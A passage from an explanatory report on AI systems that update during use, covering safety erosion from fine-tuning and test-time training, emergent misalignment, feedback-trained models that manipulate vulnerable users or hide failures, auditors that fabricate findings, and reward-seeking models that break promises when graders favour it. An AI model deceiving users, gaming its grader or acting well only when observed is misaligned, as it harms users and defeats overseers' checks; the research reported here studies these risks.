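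Test-time training can also replace part of the context. In Tandon, Dalal and colleagues' *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model attends directly to only the last 8,000 tokens and takes a gradient step after every 1,000. It retains information from older text only in its weights. With an input of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-weight version predicted text slightly better than a standard model that could attend to the whole input, and ran 2.7 times as fast.

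But the new model was very poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in the 128,000 tokens, the standard model retrieved it 99% of the time and the new model 6%. A model with the same short attention window but no weight updates managed 7%, so the updates had not improved exact recall. An assistant that stored conversations this way might remember a user's general taste in food but forget that they have a nut allergy.

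Training on a text seems to work better for answering questions about it when the text also stays in the prompt. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B questions about long dialogue histories. The model answered 33.3% correctly when it replied directly, 53.8% when it reasoned first, and 58.5% with test-time training that used about as much computation as the reasoning. On some other material, test-time training had a smaller advantage or none.

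*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that training a model on noisy parts of a document can make its answers worse, while training it on passages that contain the relevant evidence helps a lot. In the paper's method, the model picks the passages itself, so no human supervisor is needed. But a model that misreads a document may then train itself on the misreading.

### Why updates erase safety training

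These results are about accuracy and speed. An update can improve both and still cause catastrophic forgetting, because gradient descent reduces the loss only on the data in front of it. Suppose an update moves the weights by a vector *d*. The loss on some older behaviour, such as declining dangerous requests, then changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where *g* is the gradient of the old loss and *H* its curvature. If the developer trained the old behaviour thoroughly, *g* is close to zero and the second term dominates. That term grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in one direction do about a hundred times the damage of one. A developer who finds no harm after the first update has learned little about the tenth.

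Safety training is especially vulnerable to this because ordinary use provides so little to maintain it. Corrections to invoices, for example, contain no requests for malware, so the loss on them stays the same if the model stops refusing such requests. They also show the assistant doing what its user asks every time. A lack of harmful requests in the training data may also have contributed when Shao and colleagues' models became less safe while training themselves on programming problems. General abilities can suffer too. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) notes that training a particular document into the weights often makes a model worse at following instructions in general. Tandon and colleagues guard against forgetting by giving each updated part of the network a second component that never changes, and other researchers have designed updates to preserve refusals.

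In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can make it less safe even when the data is harmless. After they fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to 32%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's rose from under 1% to 16%. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples raised the rates far more, but the result for harmless data mattered more for ordinary customers, who had no reason to expect it.

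Those models are now old, and the training used many more examples than a single conversation provides. Test-time training makes much smaller changes, yet Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that adapting to the bare request, with no harmful training data, raised harmful answers in smaller models and barely did so in models with 32 and 70 billion weights. In four small open models that kept their updates between messages, learning from a hostile user's own messages raised harmful compliance by 13 percentage points on average over a frozen baseline, according to Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*

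The frozen baseline matters for the second result because a persistent user can wear down a model even when its weights never change, as the long-conversation experiments showed. Both copies of each model received the same messages, so the 13 points are on top of any effect of the conversation itself.

The comparison measures the combined effect of the new weights and the new replies they produce. Once the two copies begin to reply differently, each is responding to a different conversation, and a concession in one reply can lead to another. The combined effect is the right measure for a company deciding whether to switch learning on, but a researcher who wants to know why learning does harm needs further conditions, such as a third copy that updates on unrelated text.

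### When a narrow lesson spreads

Forgetting would explain why a model becomes less careful, but not emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

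A control experiment makes it unlikely that the model simply lost its safety training. The effect disappeared when the assistant in the examples wrote the same code for a user who had asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over dangerous code. Betley and colleagues could also make the behaviour appear only when a prompt contained a trigger, much like the formatting marker in the experiment with facts about Hitler.

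*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this first result was not limited to code or to large models. Training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. An extremely small adapter was enough to cause it, so an adapter's capacity is a poor measure of how much harm it can do.

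More reassuringly, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misbehaving model. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and predicted the misbehaviour. Bad examples in the context have a similar effect to training on them, which also suggests that training brings out a character the model has already learned.

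The worry for a system that learns in use is that it will pick up a bad habit nobody has labelled as bad. For example, a software company might adapt a coding assistant to its own repository, where programmers have skipped security checks for years, and each example would look like normal work. But Betley's team used thousands of consistently bad examples, and the control suggests that context matters, so one careless correction is much less likely to have this effect. These experiments don't establish how many mixed, partly good examples would produce it.

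### What small models leave unknown

Most of the recent experiments on weight updates used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Researchers can download such models, change them thousands of times and publish the results. They can't do this with the most capable commercial systems, whose makers control the weights and let outsiders fine-tune only some models, or none.

The problem could be better or worse in larger models. The two largest models that Antonelli and colleagues tested barely changed when they adapted to the bare request, which is encouraging. But the researchers reused training settings from smaller models, so the updates may have been relatively weak. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment most strongly in GPT-4o, then among the leading models, and in a 32-billion-weight coding model.

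The maker of a commercial assistant may also have trained it to refuse more thoroughly than a downloaded model does, and may run separate filters on its input and output, which would keep working after an update to the main model. The company's update procedure may include protections that no outsider has seen. The small-model experiments show that learning in use can weaken refusals, but the 13-point figure is not an estimate for Claude or Gemini.

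### Testing every checkpoint

In some products, the deployed model is itself small. A model with about 1 billion weights can run on a laptop and adapt to the laptop's owner without sending private data anywhere, which also means that no company sees how the model changes. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) tested how stable such models remain over a series of updates.

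They trained three models on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. Each stage used 500 examples and continued training the same adapter. After every stage, the researchers saved a checkpoint and tested it on all three tasks, including those it had not reached yet. They also measured drift on a fixed set of reference prompts that they never used for training. For each prompt, drift is

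Σ pₖ(y) log [pₖ(y) / p₀(y)]

where p₀ and pₖ are the probabilities that the original model and checkpoint *k* give to each possible next token *y*. The table shows average accuracy on the three tasks, with drift in brackets. The starting accuracies follow from the changes that the paper reports.

| Model | At the start | After banking | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% (3.0) | 43.8% (3.7) | 32.0% (8.0) |
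| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% (0.5) | 61.0% (0.4) | 59.1% (3.3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% (0.5) | 57.8% (0.7) | 48.5% (3.8) |

A drift of 8 means that the tokens the adapted Gemma was likely to produce were typically about 3,000 times as probable as they had been in the original model. After the first stage, Gemma's accuracy was close to that of the other two models but its drift was already six times theirs, so in this case the problem was visible in drift before it was visible in accuracy.

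Llama finished six points above its starting level overall, although its arithmetic score fell from 50.6% to 24.3%. All three models got worse at arithmetic during the arithmetic stage of training. The 500 training examples gave only the correct final number, so the models may have learned to answer without working through the problem.

Drift does not reliably predict a loss of accuracy, however. Qwen's drift rose from 0.4 to 3.3 in the last stage, but its average accuracy fell by only two points. Across all the checkpoints, more drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was a weak −0.29 when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks. The order also affected the outcome. With arithmetic first, Gemma finished at 40.7%, about where it had started. Users present tasks in no particular order, so a developer who tests only one sequence before release could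 miss different results from other sequences.

Paula and colleagues did not measure refusals. A developer who added dangerous requests to the reference prompts would have to score them separately, because an average can hide a large change on one prompt. If a model changes by 8 on a request for malware and stays the same on 999 other prompts, its average drift is 0.008.

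## Experiments on learning from user feedback and AI judges

In most experiments on weight updates, researchers chose the training material. A product that learns from live use has to get it from conversations, where few users rate a reply or write a better one. Most just send their next message, which an AI judge can turn into a training signal without a human reviewer.

### From a reply to a weight update

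*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. The system treats whatever follows an action, whether the user's next message or a tool's output, as feedback on that action.

A judge reads the action and what followed. It votes +1 if the action seems to have worked, −1 if it was wrong or unwanted, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The judge also decides whether the message contains a useful correction, and if so writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would then have been to choose each word. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the model without it, which makes this a form of self-distillation. The loss combines the two signals:

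L = w₁ L(vote) + w₂ L(hint)

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* are both 1 by default. Suppose a user asks the agent to correct a date in a contract. The agent replies "Done" without opening the file, and the user answers, "you should have checked the file first". The judge votes −1 and writes a hint such as "Read the file before editing it."

The vote makes every word of the reply less likely, including the harmless ones. The hint is more specific. Suppose the ordinary model would start with "Done" 60% of the time and "Opening" 10% of the time, while the model with the hint would do so 10% and 50% of the time. For each word, the system takes the difference in log probability, limits it to between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by the ordinary model's probability:

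- "Done": log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, limited to −1, times 0.6 gives −0.6.
- "Opening": log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, limited to 1, times 0.1 gives 0.1.

The hint therefore pushes strongly against "Done" and slightly towards "Opening". The system compares only the four most likely words at each position, and this example assumes they cover all the probability. The limit keeps a single hint from changing the model too much. In a separate test on problems that required tools, a fifth of the responses with the limit eventually became too long to finish, compared with half of those without it.

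Two rules in the judge's instructions could penalize correct answers and reward mistakes. The judge counts any request for a change as a failure, so if a designer asks for a blue logo and then wants to see it in green, it would mark down the blue logo even though it was correct. It also counts a tool result without an error as a success, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder without triggering an error would earn +1.

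### Ten sessions to learn a preference

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted help with school mathematics, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments on the graded work. Every session opened with a fixed request that did not mention these preferences. They counted the sessions needed before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared the full method with versions that used only votes or only hints, and with two memory systems that leave the weights unchanged.

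| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The ten-session result depends on the users sharing a model. When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than saving notes. The shared model may have learned faster partly because it received three users' data at once. It could also tell the users apart by their opening requests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two people make the same request but want opposite things.

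The preferences were also simple to satisfy. Grading counted as detailed if it reached 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!". In one example, the untrained agent's comment was just the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, the agent wrote several paragraphs of praise with emoji.

The student's preference is more troubling, because the agent earns reward for hiding signs of AI authorship. The paper describes the student as wanting to avoid appearing to rely on AI, and bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers count as signs of it. The instructions in the appendix are milder, and tell the simulated student not to ask the agent to hide its help. Even so, the trained agent wrote in plain prose that a teacher would find harder to recognise as AI-written. In the shared run, the same weights served the student and the two people assessing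 homework, but the student gave feedback without considering what those two would want.

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the agent learned but did not test whether it became less safe. They warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that trains on them directly, and that weights adapted to one person may contain private information.

### How a model learned to manipulate vulnerable users

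People sometimes give good ratings to responses that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model predicted the ratings those users would give. Training then made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings.

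| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

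Before training, the model behaved well except in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It emerged without any demonstrations from the researchers, because the model's responses varied by chance and the users' ratings favoured the harmful ones. The same training also made larger models harmful, including a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion weights.

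These experiments assumed that harmful responses could win over every user, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable and independent users. The background information for vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did so even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

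A model can get the highest possible score only by singling out vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gave everyone sound advice would please 98% of users, but one that could tell the two groups apart could please them all. In the developer's statistics, this would look like a rise in satisfaction from 98% to 100%. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

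Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues ran them, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, so a developer who checked the reasoning for bad intentions would often not have found them.

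Krueger and colleagues' simulations had suggested that the training method affects whether a learner exploits its influence on users over time. Here the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model didn't need to plan far ahead to become manipulative. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

The risk may be greater when each customer has a personal adapter, because training can tailor it to that person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be worse in models trained for individual users.

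### Adding safety data and filtering the feedback

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour did not fall much. But the model scored better on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

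In the booking experiment, filtering led to a different kind of manipulation. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch, because a traveller will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never suspect that the model raised doubts about the weather to cover up a software error.

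The filters failed for two reasons. In the booking and risky-action experiments, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour. In the therapy and political experiments, the judge caught much of it, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge let through. Repeated training can therefore turn a filter's small lapses into consistent bad behaviour by the model.

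OpenAI later had more success with added data. It mixed a small amount of material showing beneficial traits under pressure into reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The resulting model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception, harmful advice and reward hacking. Williams and colleagues may have had less success because the users in their training directly rewarded harmful answers. OpenAI's result makes added data look more promising in general, but OpenAI didn't test learning from user ratings.

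*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also supports the concern about benchmarks. Models trained in four flawed test environments learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. Their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

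### What simulated users leave out

Both Wang's and Williams's teams used language models to play the users. This let them run thousands of conversations, but the results don't measure how often real people would reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues call their setup for risky actions unrealistic because its simulated users tended to have a good experience after a harmful choice. They consider an experiment with real users very costly and potentially unethical. It would mean letting a model learn by trial and error which vulnerable people it could encourage to harm themselves.

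Some evidence comes from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues, who cite the study, argue that users should be easier to manipulate than paid evaluators, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate it. Live products have since had related problems, including a coding model that gamed its reward and a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

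Real users also rate far fewer replies than simulated users do. If 1% of conversations receive a rating and 2% of users are vulnerable, only one conversation in 5,000 is rated by a vulnerable user. A product with 100 million daily conversations would still collect 20,000 such ratings a day. A judge like the one in OpenClaw's training system removes the need for ratings, because it treats every follow-up message as feedback.

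### What AI judges save, and what they pass on

Human review of a hundred million lessons a day would take about 35,000 people, by the earlier estimate. The AI judge in Wang and colleagues' experiment ran on one of eight graphics processors and scored past replies while the agent went on serving users. A judge with twice as many weights gave nearly the same results, so at least for simple preferences the judge can be small and need little compute.

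More votes can correct a judge's random errors. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three votes will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a judge that mistakes every change of mind for a complaint will make the same error in all three votes, and the learner will then learn from that error as if it reflected what users wanted.

A learner can also discover errors that the judge's designers didn't anticipate. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. This is a particular problem in an auditor because its false reports could mislead the people who decide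 whether another model is safe.

Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. It also had to include models with no planted bad behaviour to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6. Comparisons are harder to get in live use because a user normally sees only one reply. For example, the agent in OpenClaw's training system produced one response per prompt, so its judge had no second response to compare it with.

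### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a judge that reads all the training data may miss what a student model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

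The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud's team also found it in a small Qwen model. A love of cats is harmless, but a reviewer who checks number sequences for harmful content would have no obvious reason to reject them even if the teacher's trait were harmful.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights of the teacher and student differ by a small vector *d*, which represents the trait. For a given input, their outputs differ by about g · d, where *g* shows how the output responds to changes in the weights. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

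Δθ = η (g · d) g,  so that  d · Δθ = η (g · d)² ≥ 0

The last expression is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait. The argument requires the two models to start from nearly the same weights, and it is only an analogy for the experiment with cats, where the teacher's trait came from its prompt.

The teacher in Wang and colleagues' system is the same model as the student and also gets its special knowledge from a prompt. A hint about checking files could therefore pass other effects of the prompt to the student, but the experiment did not test for this.

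*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the usual kind of adapter. If this is right, subliminal learning could still affect assistants that use a personal adapter for each customer. The explanation is difficult to check on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### When a model sides with its grader

Training on a judge's scores can also make a model what researchers call reward-seeking, meaning that it considers what would earn a high score and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. For example, a model that could rig its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking. Its good behaviour depends on expecting someone to check, so it offers little reassurance if nobody checks most of what the model does.

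Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what users want, so a model that seeks reward behaves like one that tries to serve users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They did not put the new information about graders in the prompt, because a model might recognise it as a test.

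Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that users prefer the longer form. For the other copy they claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often they used the compact form, *R*. The measure of reward-seeking is

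Δ = log [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log [R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

where *R₁* is the rate when the grader supposedly prefers the compact form and *R₂* the rate when users do. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader in every pairing, averaged over 14 coding tests. This rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Results changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader.

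Another experiment tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it would help the agent finish its task. This time the documents described a conflict between the grader and the company's leadership. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
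|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before seeing any of the documents, so the documents had their largest effect when they led the model to believe that its grader rewarded honesty. The model's honesty then depends on what it believes about the grader, even though this result makes it look easy to correct. The same pattern appeared in a test where the agent could falsify reports to a regulator.

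To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the method could identify that authority. It usually could, but in three of four tests a model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. That model had also leaned towards the grader before this training, so the rise across o3's checkpoints is better evidence than any single model's score. The study involved no real or simulated users, and their supposed preferences existed only in the documents.

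Later results suggest that the effect depends on the training. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preferred loop style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the version that had learned to cheat and 2 for the original. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, also found more reward-seeking in versions of these two models that they had trained on tasks where cheating was possible. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

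### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often vary a model's training to keep it from learning a habit that works on only one kind of task. Varied training can also reinforce a strategy that works on every kind. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model can either learn a separate habit for each kind of task or learn to please the grader, which works on every kind. At the start, grader-pleasing is 1,000 times rarer than any of the habits. Over the whole run, a strategy that earns reward on every task becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common. If there are *K* equally frequent kinds of task, each habit earns reward on only one task in *K* and grows by exp(10/K). The final odds of grader-pleasing against any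 one habit are then

exp(10 − 10/K) / 1,000

The odds in favour of pleasing the grader remain 1 to 1,000 with one kind of task, but rise to about 1 to 7 with two kinds and to 8 to 1 with ten. The amount of training is the same in each case, but more variety divides it among more habits.

In the essay's model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more varied the training must be, and this threshold is roughly a straight line when rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

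A toy model can't show how strong this effect is in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on real models and hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

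A deployed model's tasks can vary widely, from writing invoices to answering medical questions. If one AI judge scores all of this work, tailoring responses to what the judge rewards may be the only strategy that raises scores on every task. This assumes that the model can learn what the judge rewards. An assistant that learns from many users would have many chances to do so, because it receives a score after almost every message.

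## Robot trials in which people correct the machine at work

In most of the experiments so far, the supervision came from a simulated user or an AI judge, so the results don't show how much help a system needs from real people. Robot trials can measure this directly. A person watches a robot arm, takes over the controls when something goes wrong and then hands them back, while software records who is in control at every step. Let π_R be the robot's policy and π_H the person's, and let *I(s)* be 1 if the person takes over in situation *s* and 0 otherwise. Together they follow the policy

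π(a | s) = I(s) π_H(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) π_R(a | s)

The average of *I* over all steps is the intervention rate, the share of the work that the person did. Researchers can compare this rate between rounds of learning and can also test how well the robot works alone.

### One cycle of correction

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that learns from such takeovers. The robot first copies 30 to 80 human demonstrations of a task and then starts work. If it gets a gear stuck, for example, the supervisor overrides it with a hand controller, frees the gear and lets go.

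A takeover gives the robot both kinds of feedback. The person's movements are a directive signal, and the timing of the takeover is an evaluative signal about what the robot was doing just before. The supervisor took about two seconds to react, which is roughly 15 robot actions, so Sirius treats the 15 actions before each takeover as probable mistakes. It then gives each step a weight for retraining:

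w = P*(k) / P(k)

Here *P(k)* is the share of the data that belongs to category *k*, and *P\*(k)* is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set this to one half for takeovers and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. With invented but plausible starting shares, this gives:

| Kind of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
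|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot working normally | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Robot just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Person in control | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Training minimises the average of −w log π(a | s), so in this example one corrected step counts as much as 11 ordinary robot steps. The robot keeps working with its old policy while the new one trains, then switches, and the cycle repeats. In simulation, the policy did best when takeovers made up half the training data. The researchers suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves the data with too little variety.

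Researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two tasks on real hardware, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. Each task had three rounds of work and retraining. The robot and its supervisor together completed every task. After the last round, the robot working alone outperformed the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The intervention rate fell over the rounds in all four tasks, and by the third round the robot fitting gears needed very little help.

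The team's perfect record depended on a person watching constantly, so it isn't evidence that the robot was safe by itself. The results on real hardware came from one training run and 32 trials per method, so a single trial changes the success rate by about three percentage points. Each task also had only one supervisor.

A longer version of *Robot Learning on the Job* examined how much results depend on the supervisor. Twelve students each demonstrated the simulated nut task 50 times and then supervised 150 attempts. Individual students controlled between 19% and 57% of the steps. Policies trained on a single student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time. An intervention rate therefore reflects the supervisor's skill and caution as well as the robot's ability.

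### How a robot decides when to ask

One person can't watch a whole warehouse of robots this closely. The robots could instead ask for help, as in the theory of learning with a mentor, but they would then have to recognise when they need it.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a budget for how often the robot requests help, such as on 1% of steps. The robot requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the human data and compare the actions they propose. A separate model estimates the chance of completing the task. With a 1% budget, the software sets the threshold for each measure so that 1% of the situations the robot has already encountered would cross it.

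The table compares three ways of training a simulated robot to thread a ring over a cylinder. The figures for human help are averages over successful training runs.

| Who decides when the person helps | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Later successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the robot only copies demonstrations | None | None | 24 of 100 |
| The person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
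| The robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

The robot that asked for help had fewer takeovers but received more than twice as many human actions as the robot whose supervisor decided when to step in. Counting takeovers therefore understates how much supervision it had. The extra human data may also explain part of its better result. When help was available after training, both robots succeeded in all 20 tests. On a real surgical robot routing a cable, the method in which the robot asks for help succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 when the supervisor decided when to step in, a difference too small to mean much.

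Robots' requests for help were more useful when one person supervised several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. When the robots used ThriftyDAgger to decide when to ask for help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks while the person also played a card-matching game. When the person had to watch all three robots and decide when to help, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks, even though the person had no game to play.

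### Conformal prediction

A budget limits the amount of human work but not the risk. Conformal prediction instead starts with a chosen error rate, *ε*, and the number of questions follows from it. The method uses a calibration set, a collection of cases whose right answers are known, to turn a model's confidence scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability 1 − *ε*.

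Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The model proposes four options, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option *y* a confidence *f(y)*. For every calibration case, the software calculates 1 − *f*(right answer), which is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. With *N* cases, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

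⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the designer wants the set to contain the right option 90% of the time. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. Someone then tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal:

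| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Keeps two options and asks |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Keeps one option and acts |

If the designer accepts 80% instead, the position is 16. If the 16th score is 0.55, the robot keeps only options with a confidence of at least 0.45, so it puts the plastic bowl in without asking, even after the ambiguous instruction.

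The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the 19 old ones. If it does, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 are sorted, so there is at least an 18 in 20 chance that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest old score. Whenever that is true, the robot keeps the right option. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, although the robot will ask more questions if the model is poor. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the method needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives.

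The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution and the person answers correctly. The robot must also carry out the chosen step properly, because the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes such as dropping the bowl. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the robot could do worse with metal bowls. The guarantee also counts a fire and a cold dinner as equally serious failures.

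Even a robot that learns nothing can break the independence requirement, because each action affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step as the confidence for the task. The steps within a task can then depend on one another, as long as the tasks are independent.

When a robot learns on the job, every update to its weights changes its confidence scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The developer can rescore the calibration cases with the new model, provided it never trained on them, although a model that proposes different options may need new labels. Rescoring does not help if the household has bought different bowls or started giving different instructions. The cases the robot asked about would be a poor replacement calibration set because they are mostly difficult. A learning robot therefore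 needs a regular supply of randomly chosen, labelled cases, including some where it was confident, so people must still do some of the work that asking was meant to save.

### Robot foundation models that learn from their own work

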